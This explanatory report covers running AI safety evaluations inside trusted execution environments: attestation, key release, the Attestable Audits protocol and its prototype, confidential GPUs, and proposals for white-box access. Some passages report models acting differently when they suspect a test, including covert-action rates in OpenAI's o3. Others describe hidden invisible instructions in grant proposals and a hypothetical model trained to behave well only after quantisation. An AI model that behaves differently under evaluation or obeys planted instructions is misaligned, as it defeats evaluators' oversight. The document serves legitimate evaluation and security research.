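# Running AI safety evaluations and safeguards inside a third party's trusted execution environment

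## What a trusted execution environment does, and why evaluators and developers would use someone else's

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the software inside, so people elsewhere can check what is running before they send anything in. Hospitals and drug companies use enclaves to pool patient records they could not otherwise share. AI developers and the organisations that test their models have recently begun trying them on a similar problem, in which each side needs to use something the other must keep secret.

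An outside organisation that tests a model (an evaluator) usually reaches it through the developer's API, the interface that lets other programs send it prompts. The developer's servers receive every prompt in plain text. This is a problem for an evaluator with a fixed set of secret questions, because a model that has trained on them will score better than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this happens, including a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. Contracts and no-logging promises have long kept outside questions confidential, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honour them, and questions can leak into the next training run by accident.

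The obvious alternative is for the evaluator to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run the test on its own machines. This is easy when the weights are openly published. Developers of proprietary models mostly refuse, understandably, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, strip out its safety measures and fine-tune it for harm. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* calls the cost of doing this trivial compared with the cost of training. Some evaluators with close ties to a developer do get weights for particular tests, such as probing the model's internal activations. But Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

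### The parties and what they fear

Moving the test to a third party's computer does not solve this by itself, because the third party could also copy both secrets. Using an enclave involves four parties.

The developer fears that the evaluator, or whoever runs the machine, will copy the model's weights or the code that runs them. The evaluator fears that the developer will see the test questions, and that the machine's operator will secretly run a different program and send back made-up results. Trask and colleagues call the concern about exposing weights, code or questions "privacy" and the concern about made-up results "veracity". An arrangement that addresses only one of these is not much use for testing.

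The host, typically a cloud company, owns or operates the machine. It wants to be able to show that it cannot see what its customers are doing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes this one of the requirements. The paper's threat model assumes that an attacker completely controls every machine and network around the enclave, and that each party regards the others as attackers.

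The last party is the hardware vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which makes the processor and vouches for it. The vendor never handles anyone's secrets in normal operation, but everyone depends on it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave still requires trust, but argue that it makes the guarantees harder to break because the host and the vendor would have to collude. That argument depends on how separate the two companies are. A single firm that designs the chip, runs the data centre and owns the model could break the guarantees on its own.

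### How an outsider comes to trust the machine

Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it. While the decrypted data is in working memory, it can be read by the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that lets several virtual machines share one server) and the host's administrative tools. Mathematical methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not mature enough for models of today's size.

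An enclave uses hardware to protect a running program from the host. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software, including the host's, can read the key. The processor also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging aids inside the enclave, which would otherwise let the host watch the program run.

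A remote evaluator also needs a way to tell a real enclave from an ordinary server posing as one. The manufacturer therefore burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the enclave is real.

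Next the outsider needs to know what software the enclave contains. As each layer loads, the layer before it computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. Firmware hashes the kernel before handing over control, and so on up through the startup system and the container software to the application. These hashes are the enclave's measurement. On machines that use a Trusted Platform Module, a security component for storing such values, software cannot simply overwrite a stored measurement. It can only extend it: the new value is the hash of the old value joined to the latest layer's hash,

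*new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next layer)*

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The final value therefore depends on every layer and on the order in which they loaded.

The enclave then produces an attestation, a report that contains the measurement and is signed with the hardware-rooted key. The report also includes a nonce, a random number that the evaluator picks and sends beforehand. Without the nonce, the host could record a good attestation, change the software, and then replay the old report. The report also includes a public key that the enclave generated at startup. The evaluator encrypts its messages so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them, and that private key never leaves the enclave. If the report did not include this public key, the host could pass along a valid report from a real enclave while the evaluator's connection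 ended at another machine.

The developer can use the same report to control its weights, through attested key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them anywhere convenient. A separate key server holds the decryption key.
2. The enclave opens a secure connection to the key server. The host relays the traffic and cannot read it.
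3. The enclave sends its attestation, with its temporary public key inside.
4. The key server checks the signature and the measurement. If they match what the developer approved, it encrypts the decryption key to that public key and sends it back.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key server runs. The cloud company's own key service is convenient because it can already check attestations, but an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account can get the weights with a single edit to the release policy, without attacking the enclave. Running the key server on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer must then write the attestation checks itself, which the paper treats as a challenging engineering task. The strictest option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never exists outside it. RAND's 2024 report on securing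 model weights effectively requires this at the top two of its five levels of protection.

Approved measurements also become outdated. If a developer finds a flaw in an old enclave program but forgets to withdraw approval of its measurement, a thief can run the flawed version, present a genuine attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

### Why a hash needs readable source

A measurement is a long number, and a match shows only that the enclave runs a particular piece of software. The evaluator still has to know what that software does, since it might forward every question to the developer. Trask and colleagues give a less malicious example, an enclave that runs a remote-login service with no firewall. An administrator could log in and change the code after the attestation was sent. The measurement would correctly identify the original software, but the evaluator could not use it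 to tell what the enclave was running after the change.

The same example counts against their speculation that if a model under test tampered with its test software, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the run would halt. A measurement taken when the software is loaded would not detect later tampering, so something inside the enclave would have to keep re-measuring the software while it ran.

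Somebody has to read the source code and then establish that the measured file came from it. A reproducible build makes the second step possible, because anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. It does not matter who builds the official copy, since anyone can build their own and compare. One honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiled program, the container that holds it and the final enclave image. Where a stage is not, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools that compare the finished program with its source, or a ready-made program from an independent party that others have already checked.

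Reproducibility is hard to achieve. Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave product, runs an open-source operating system, and Google publishes the expected hashes. But Trask and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot repeat the individual builds, because private signing keys go into them.

Developers do not want to publish everything, so they usually make the measured program a generic loader with no secrets in it, then bring in the model's weights and architecture as encrypted data. Anyone can then read the loader, and it works for many models.

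The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantees to hold: the hardware, firmware, kernel, container software and application. Part of it stays closed to outsiders whatever the builders do, because nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the processor's microcode or the firmware of its security processor. Trask and colleagues accept this because, they argue, anyone relying on the vendor's signature already trusts the vendor. They add that the version of this firmware is bound into the signing key, so an evaluator can refuse versions that are too old, and that the firmware is the same for every customer, so a host cannot secretly give one customer a special version.

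An evaluator that doesn't want to write its own attestation checks can delegate them. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes an arrangement in which Intel's verification service checks attestations from Google's machines, so the host does not vouch for itself.

### A small example

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about making pathogens, and a developer has agreed to a test. The developer rents a machine from a cloud company, starts an enclave there and publishes the source code of everything it says it has loaded. The evaluator builds the software from that code and records three hashes. Then it sends the enclave a random number and receives an attestation.

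The signature leads back to the vendor's certificate, and the random number is the right one, so the report is genuine and fresh. The evaluator now compares the hashes (shortened here, and invented):

| Layer | Evaluator's own build | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and kernel | 7c1e…04 | 7c1e…04 |
| Container software | b93a…5d | b93a…5d |
| Test program | 20f6…e8 | d41b…77 |

The test program differs, so the evaluator closes the connection and sends no questions.

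The evaluator does not know what went wrong. The developer may have rebuilt the program with a newer version of some library, or someone may have added a line that copies every prompt to a log. Even a one-character edit produces an unrelated hash, so the evaluator can't tell from the hash how much changed. It can withhold the questions without knowing the cause, because doing so only delays the evaluation. If the developer publishes the changed source, the evaluator can read it, rebuild it, check that the hash is d41b…77, and begin again with a new random number.

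### From processes to racks of GPUs

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, limited each enclave to a single process. Programmers had to separate out the sensitive part of an application and rewrite it to run inside. AMD's SEV followed in 2017, and its successor SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX arrived in the early 2020s. All three protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can run existing software with little or no modification. However, the trusted computing base is larger because it includes a complete operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system can weaken the protection.

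This was still not enough for large AI models, because their heavy computation happens on a GPU or another accelerator. If the enclave covers only the CPU, anyone who can read the accelerator's memory can take the weights. The first confidential GPU was NVIDIA's H100, which can join an enclave, attest to its own state and encrypt its traffic with the CPU. It shipped with this feature in July 2023. NVIDIA had begun the research because one customer asked for it, as elsiejang1 learned at an industry workshop in 2025.

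The usual set-up pairs a CPU enclave with a GPU enclave. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across, and the GPU decrypts them in its own protected memory. An outsider therefore has to check both enclaves. NVIDIA runs a service that compares the GPU's signed report and the CPU's measurements with known good values before anyone releases a key. Its Blackwell generation extends the protection to as many as eight GPUs joined by encrypted links, with a slowdown of less than 10% in NVIDIA's own tests. NVIDIA claims that its newer Vera Rubin systems, which it lists as in full production, protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Protecting many GPUs together matters because the largest models have trillions of parameters, too many for one GPU to hold.

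Judging by what they have published, other makers are behind. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the features of its new MI400 series. These protections are useful, but an outsider would also need attestation to find out what is running. AMD also has a method of attaching a GPU to an enclave on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat such bridging in general as a fallback and warn that it is not fully secure.

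Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, had no on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's when elsiejang1 surveyed the field. AWS does let customers verify the software on a whole rented machine, including machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025), but attesting the machine is different from having an enclave on the chip. This attestation also relies on Amazon's own security hardware, so the host and the hardware vendor are the same company.

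Google's TPUs also lacked the feature until Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Google、機密推論向け「TPU 8tx」と2チップ構成の「TPU 8i Max」を発表* (2026). The system pairs Google's accelerator with an AMD processor and is meant to protect data and weights in hardware during processing. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* noted that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed it as "Coming soon."

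In late 2026, anyone who runs a large model in an enclave that includes the accelerator will almost certainly use NVIDIA GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU. Google Cloud rents out such machines, and Google's own pilot with a Gemini model ran on an H100. A developer whose software is built for other chips has to port the model first.

### Three ways to use the machinery

An enclave allows a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer does not see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator does not see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, announces whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They send their numbers only after both have checked the attestation. In an AI evaluation, the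 developer sends weights, the evaluator sends questions, and the program outputs a score. The side that rents the machine gains only the power to switch it off.

The AI case is a little harder than this comparison suggests. The millionaires' program can release only one fact, whereas a language model produces text that can carry much more information, including pieces of the questions. The enclave therefore needs egress control, which means rules enforced inside it that limit what data can leave and how much. If only totals leave, the questions are fairly safe, but the evaluator has less information for investigating odd results.

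**A developer's safeguard runs in a customer's enclave.** Some customers want a model on their own premises, for speed or secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this among the uses of enclaves, with the aim of hiding the weights from the customer. The same key release can also enforce a safeguard. Suppose the measured software includes a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons, and every prompt has to pass through it. If the customer removes the classifier, the measurement changes, the key server does not release the key, and the weights stay encrypted.

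A machine hosted by the customer is harder to secure than one in a cloud company's data centre. The customer has it in its own building for as long as it likes and may have a motive to open it up, so this is where physical attacks on enclaves matter most. RAND made protection against such attacks a condition for its fourth level of security, and said in 2024 that confidential GPUs still lacked this protection.

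**An agreed monitor reads private traffic.** Users may want a guarantee that neither the developer nor the host can read their conversations. Apple already offers something similar on Google's machines. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that the two companies had built a platform there for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests confidentially. But perfect privacy would also hide misuse. A monitor inside the enclave could read the plain text and report only what everyone had agreed to beforehand, such as a count of flagged conversations or a single conversation that crossed a set threshold. Users could read the monitor's source code and check its measurement before they typed anything. They would also have to accept its rules, since a monitor that exports every conversation it flags can pass attestation as easily as one that exports only a weekly total.

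### "This code ran" and "this model is safe"

The word "attestation" has a second meaning in AI governance that is easy to confuse with the hardware one. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A hardware attestation by itself shows only that, to the extent the hardware is secure, a genuine processor loaded certain software and a certain encrypted channel ends inside the enclave. If that software is a test program that signs its output with the enclave's own key, an outsider can also be confident that the program produced the score and that nobody altered it in transit.

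An attested score can still be wrong. Suppose the scoring code counts an empty answer as a refusal, and the model gave empty answers to half of the dangerous questions because someone had set its output limit too low. Every hash would match, and the model would look cautious. A developer could also supply a tamer model than the one it sells, because a generic loader has the same measurement whichever model it loads. The substitution could go unnoticed unless the program also hashes the weights and somebody compares that hash with the model in actual use. Even with the right weights and a sound scorer, the attested result covers only the questions in the test. The evaluator has to argue on other grounds for how the model behaves on other questions, as it would after a test on an ordinary computer.

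## A protocol and prototype for benchmarks with attested results

A developer that wants to show its model passed a safety test also has to show that customers are getting the same model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose using enclaves to do both. An enclave runs the benchmark and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later prompts the model, an enclave signs the reply in a way that links it to that score. The researchers, all at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype and ran three benchmarks on it with a small open-weight model.

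The protocol is designed for a setting where the developer won't share its weights, the evaluator will show its test only to a regulator, and everything runs on machines owned by a third party that none of them trusts.

### Goals and attackers

The design has six goals:

1. **Model verifiability.** The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
2. **Audit verifiability.** Every result belongs to an approved version of the test.
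3. **Confidentiality.** The weights and the test questions both stay secret.
4. **Transparency.** Anyone can look up the hashes of the enclave's base image, the model and the test, and can check how the image was built.
5. **Statelessness.** Nothing from one user's session remains in memory for the next.
6. **Output verifiability.** A user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A network attacker can intercept, alter or fake messages between the parties. A physical and privileged attacker controls the machine and can take snapshots of its memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, or use side channels (indirect clues such as timing). The threat model excludes denial of service, so a host could still publish selectively by cutting the connection before a bad score gets out.

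### The cryptography

The protocols need three standard tools: a hash function, a key encapsulation mechanism and authenticated encryption. A key encapsulation mechanism lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open network. The enclave generates a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*. Anyone who has *pk* can use it to produce a new secret key *k* and an encrypted copy of it, *c*. They send *c* to the enclave, which recovers *k* using *sk*. Authenticated encryption encrypts data under *k* and makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted data.

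The software inside the enclave can also call a function ATTEST({*d*, …}) on some data *d*, and the hardware returns *d* with the enclave's measurement and a signature over both. The signature proves that software with that measurement submitted *d*, but not that *d* is true.

In the paper, A(*in* → *out*) denotes an attestation that a measured program took an input with one hash and produced an output with another. The rest of the design consists of three such attestations and a way to connect them.

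### Preparing the model

The enclaves in the prototype had too little memory for a full-sized model, so the design includes an optional quantisation step, which shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Running this step inside an enclave lets the developer prove that the smaller model came from the full-sized one without showing anyone either version.

1. The enclave generates *pk* and *sk*, and publishes ATTEST({*pk*}).
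2. The developer checks the signature and the measurement. It uses *pk* to make *k* and *c*, encrypts its model M under *k*, and sends both to the enclave.
3. The enclave recovers *k* and decrypts M.
4. It quantises M to get the smaller model Mq, and hashes both.
5. It produces A(M → Mq) = ATTEST({hash of M, hash of Mq}).
6. It encrypts Mq under *k* and returns it to the developer, publishes the attestation, and shuts down.

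Step 6 of the paper's pseudocode mistakenly encrypts Mq with *c* instead of *k*. Since *c* travels over the open network, anyone listening could then decrypt the model. The main text describes the step correctly.

### Running the audit

The test consists of audit code AC, which asks the questions and scores the answers, and an audit dataset AD, which contains the questions.

1. A new enclave generates a key pair and publishes ATTEST({*pk*}).
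2. The developer checks this and sends Mq, encrypted under a key *k*₁.
3. The evaluator makes the same check and sends AC and AD, encrypted under a different key *k*₂.
4. The enclave recovers both keys and decrypts everything.
5. It starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running code it doesn't trust, and runs AC against Mq on the questions in AD. A single aggregate result R comes out.
6. It produces A(Mq, AC+AD → R), a signed statement containing the hash of Mq, the hash of the test and R.
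7. It publishes R and the attestation, and shuts down.

The pseudocode has two more mistakes here. It uses the developer's locked key instead of the evaluator's, so the enclave could not decrypt the test. More seriously, it leaves R out of the data that the hardware signs, so anyone could attach a better score to a real signature. In the main text, the attestation covers R, and anyone building the system should follow that version.

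The sandbox stops the developer's and the evaluator's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, but the model and the audit code share it, so it does not protect them from each other. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises a similar weakness in another platform, Cocos AI, whose manifest lists the programs and datasets in an enclave but does not restrict how data moves between them. The main protection in Attestable Audits is that only R leaves the enclave. Malicious audit code could still hide a few bits of the weights in the last digits of R, so it would be sensible for the enclave to round the score.

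### Answering a user

1. A third enclave downloads the attestations from the earlier steps.
2. It generates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing *pk* and the downloaded attestations.
3. The developer sends its model, encrypted. The enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash is not the one in the earlier attestations.
4. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends a prompt *p*, encrypted.
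5. The enclave runs the model on *p* and gets a reply *x*.
6. It produces A(M, *p* → *x*, R) = ATTEST({hash of M, *p*, *x*, R}).
7. It encrypts *x* and this attestation, sends them to the user, and shuts down.

The user's software can now check the reply. It checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the measurement matches the published inference program, and that the prompt and reply in the attestation are the ones the user sent and received. Then it looks up the audit record. If the developer is serving the small model, that model's hash should appear there directly. If the developer is serving the full model, its hash should appear in A(M → Mq), and the hash of Mq should appear in the audit record. R has to be the same in both places, and the hash of the test has to be one that the regulator approved.

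Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The user has a signed record containing the question, the answer, the model's hash and its audit score, so the developer cannot plausibly claim that the user made up the answer or used a different model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take such records to a regulator as evidence that an audit missed something. They add that the checks also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

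The attestations go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't secretly edit. Without one, a developer could show a regulator one audit and its customers another, or withdraw an embarrassing result. However, the log can't preserve attestations that are never submitted to it.

This scheme lacks some things a working service would need. Schnabl and colleagues promise every user session a fresh enclave, and their pseudocode shuts the enclave down after each reply. In the prototype, copying a model into an enclave took up to two minutes, so a busy service would need a pool of enclaves with the model already loaded, or a reliable way to erase a session without restarting. They also leave replay protection and key rotation out of their listings, but acknowledge that a real system needs both. Even with these added, they say, a user might extract information about the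 model by sending it carefully chosen prompts.

Another gap concerns the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's input. It can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. The prototype's toxicity test told the model little more than to be helpful, whereas a commercial product may have pages of instructions. If the system prompt is not part of the measured software, the user cannot tell whether the model was audited with the same one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by making each output's attestation cover the system prompt and a nonce from whoever is checking.

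The transparency goal also depends on outsiders being able to rebuild the enclave's software. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), it is unclear whether widely deployed enclaves support this. Two of the Cambridge researchers have worked on an alternative, *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which uses enclaves to compile software on machines nobody has to trust and so link the finished program to its source code.

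### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues wrote their prototype in Rust and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantised to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; XSum, where the model summarises a document; and ToxicChat, which has user messages for testing whether a model produces toxic replies.

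They compared the enclave with two ordinary CPU machines running the same 4-bit model. One had the same number of processor cores as the enclave, and the other cost the same per hour. They also ran the model at 16 bits on an NVIDIA L40S graphics card. "Summary similarity" in the table measures how close the model's summaries were to reference summaries, and higher scores are better.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
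|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Summary similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, calculated from the prices in the paper's table ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for CPU inference *without* an enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU: generating 100,000 tokens would take some 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

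Most of this difference comes from running a language model on a CPU, not from the enclave. With four cores each, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost twice as much because a Nitro enclave takes its cores from a larger host machine, so the researchers had to rent eight cores to give it four. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also found that Intel's CPU enclaves reduced throughput by under 10% when running Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

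Memory was harder to deal with. A Nitro enclave has no disk, so it has to keep its files in memory, and it can need several times as much memory as its starting image takes up. The researchers therefore left the weights and datasets out of the image and sent them in after startup. They also complain about thin documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software libraries.

Amazon was both the host and the hardware vendor in this set-up, but the protocol does not require this. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to work with Intel's and AMD's enclaves, but left building those versions for later.

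### What quantisation does to the result

If the developer serves the full model, the audit score comes from a different, smaller model. A(M → Mq) proves that an approved program made the small model from the full one. It doesn't prove that the two behave alike, although the paper calls the audit of the small model "a valid approximation."

On MMLU the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 58.9%. This gap probably overstates the effect of quantisation. The enclave figure includes answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, and leaving those out raises it to 57.4%. The paper also gives a score of 54.6% for the GPU model but doesn't make clear how it relates to the 58.9%. If the lower figure is the one that includes unparsable answers, the like-for-like gap is about three points. The runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at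 once. Random variation matters too, since the same 4-bit model scored from 48.6% to 52.6% on the three CPU set-ups.

The researchers separately compared quantised versions of the model outside the enclave. Counting only valid answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% on MMLU and the 8-bit version scored 57.5%. In the toxicity test, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that quantisation may have minimal effect on toxicity, but these counts are too small to show that the versions are equally safe. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat consists of jailbreak attempts, or about nine prompts in 500, so the test provides very little evidence of how well each version resists deliberate misuse.

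Averages can also hide the behaviour that matters most. Quantisation might remove some detail of how to make a pathogen, making the tested model look safer than the full model that customers get. A dishonest developer might even train a model to behave well only after the approved program has quantised it, and all of the hashes would still match.

The simplest fix is to serve the small model, which the protocol allows. The score is then for the model the customer is using, but the developer has to accept somewhat lower quality. The other fix is to audit the full model in a larger enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest keeping the preparation step for other changes, such as fine-tuning, but the problem is worse there because fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour.

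### Better hardware since the prototype

The June 2025 paper describes confidential GPUs as a future improvement. They had no multi-GPU support at the time, and the paper estimates that a version built on them might cost as little as five times what ordinary inference costs.

That limit no longer applies. NVIDIA has a mode for its H100 and H200 systems that puts eight GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine, though it leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to save time. The newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt those links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested them by running a model with 229 billion parameters with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small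 slowdown, and they did not test whether the protection works.

Their low figures also depend on careful configuration. In confidential mode, the CPU encrypts every command it sends to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds per command. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate commands for each step of text generation, the protected run took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times. Standard software that does not bundle them can lose 30 to 40% of its throughput.

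Workloads with long prompts and short answers can lose that much too. Multiple-choice benchmarks are like this, because the model reads a whole question and replies with one letter, so some evaluations may slow down more than chat services do. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends planning for 15 to 25% extra capacity on a single H100. Even a 40% loss is small compared with the prototype's factor of 48.

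A model with a few hundred billion parameters can therefore be audited this way without the crude compression the prototype needed. Models too large for one machine are still a problem, and Trask and colleagues list clusters as future work.

### ManaTEE and grant evaluation

*Laminator* (2024), which slightly predates Attestable Audits, used an enclave's key to sign claims about a model. It produced "property cards", documents whose claims about the model a reader can verify. More recent projects have applied this idea to particular situations.

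Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes TikTok's open-source framework of the same name, which is for developers that want to prove a model's performance to a partner or regulator. The developer loads its model into an Intel or AMD enclave, and both sides agree on an evaluation script, perhaps from lm-evaluation-harness, a popular collection of benchmarks. The enclave runs the script and signs the results, a nonce, and hashes of the model and script. The developer then sends the results and the attestation to the other side.

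This protocol does roughly the same job as the audit step in Attestable Audits, but it hides less, because both sides know the script and the developer can therefore see the test. Sun and Choi describe no later step that shows a user which model produced a reply. They also claim that even a malicious script can't extract the model, but this holds only if the enclave limits what the script can output. They say that the attestation's *eat_nonce* field contains the model's hash, but that hash is the same on every run, so it can't show that a report is fresh.

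*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. It keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and rubric it had announced. The enclave therefore signs a bundle for each proposal containing the output, a timestamp, the attestation, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output.

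An outside auditor compares the measurement in the bundle with a public manifest of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. The agency signs this manifest when it adopts the policy and puts it in a transparency log, so it can't secretly change the rules later. Bicakci recommends a log like those that browsers use for website certificates. Such a log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash. Anyone who has kept an old copy of that hash can check that the current log still contains every earlier entry. Bicakci also warns that an agency that holds its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

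A grant applicant can hide instructions to the model in invisible text, which isn't a risk with a benchmark's fixed questions. The design strips out such text before the proposal reaches the model and records anything suspicious. This cleaning happens outside the enclave, so an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to be sure that the agency didn't remove something that would have helped the applicant. Bicakci presents no prototype or measurements, so it is unknown how hard this would be with thousands of messy PDFs.

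*Cove* argues that building a new protocol for every kind of audit is wasteful, and offers reusable parts that several parties can combine. It includes an open-source implementation on Intel hardware and reports using it to run a benchmark with attested results. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the hardware vendor's signature with a mathematical proof, but they are still far too slow for large language models.

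### Running one audit on several vendors' hardware

All the enclave designs rely on the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several vendors' enclaves, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. Someone who distrusts Amazon could rely on the Intel run. *Dstack* (2025) makes this easier with software containers that can move between kinds of enclave.

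The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that every enclave needs a copy of the model weights and the benchmark questions, so an attacker who breaks into any one enclave gets both.

Suppose there are three platforms, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each (an invented figure). If a regulator accepts a score only when enclaves on all three attest to it, the attacker has to break all three to forge one, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one platform leaks the secrets is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single platform. If the regulator instead accepts whichever attestation the developer hands over, forging a score becomes easier than with a single platform, because breaking any one of the three is enough.

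The gain in integrity would be smaller than this because the platforms are not independent. A large model would probably run on NVIDIA GPUs in every case, so switching from an Intel CPU to an AMD one changes only half of the system. All the enclaves would also run the same audit code, including any bugs in it. Honest runs may not agree exactly, since the prototype's MMLU scores varied by four points between ordinary CPU machines. The parties would have to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate.

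Bicakci recommends using several vendors for high-stakes decisions, but does not discuss the added risk of leaks. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on which parts of the audit are secret. With an open-weight model and a public benchmark, there is nothing to leak, so extra vendors cost only money. With a proprietary model and secret questions about pathogens, a leak could be worse than a forged score, and rerunning the test can't undo it. In that case, the evaluator would do better to use only the platform it trusts most.

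## Prototypes that let evaluators examine a model's internals

Attestable Audits sends prompts to a model, scores the replies and releases a single result. This is black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Some evaluators also want white-box access, which covers the values a model computes on the way to an answer and sometimes the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues for this. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) addresses how to give outsiders such access securely ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI).

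The argument has become stronger because some models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed speculation about being in a test from that reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

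That experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which ordinary API access doesn't allow, but it didn't require looking inside the model. Internals matter when a model suspects a test and doesn't write this down. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic looked for both written and unwritten signs of such suspicion in its Mythos Preview model, and found written signs at a rate of 0.8% and unwritten signs at 6.5%. The second figure depends on how well Anthropic's tools read the model's internal state, which an outsider can't check without similar access. Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits from wider access, but that doesn't change what an outsider would need to check the figure.

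The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The Code is more specific about access for a developer's own evaluators, and mentions activations and gradients. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

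### What evaluators can learn from internals

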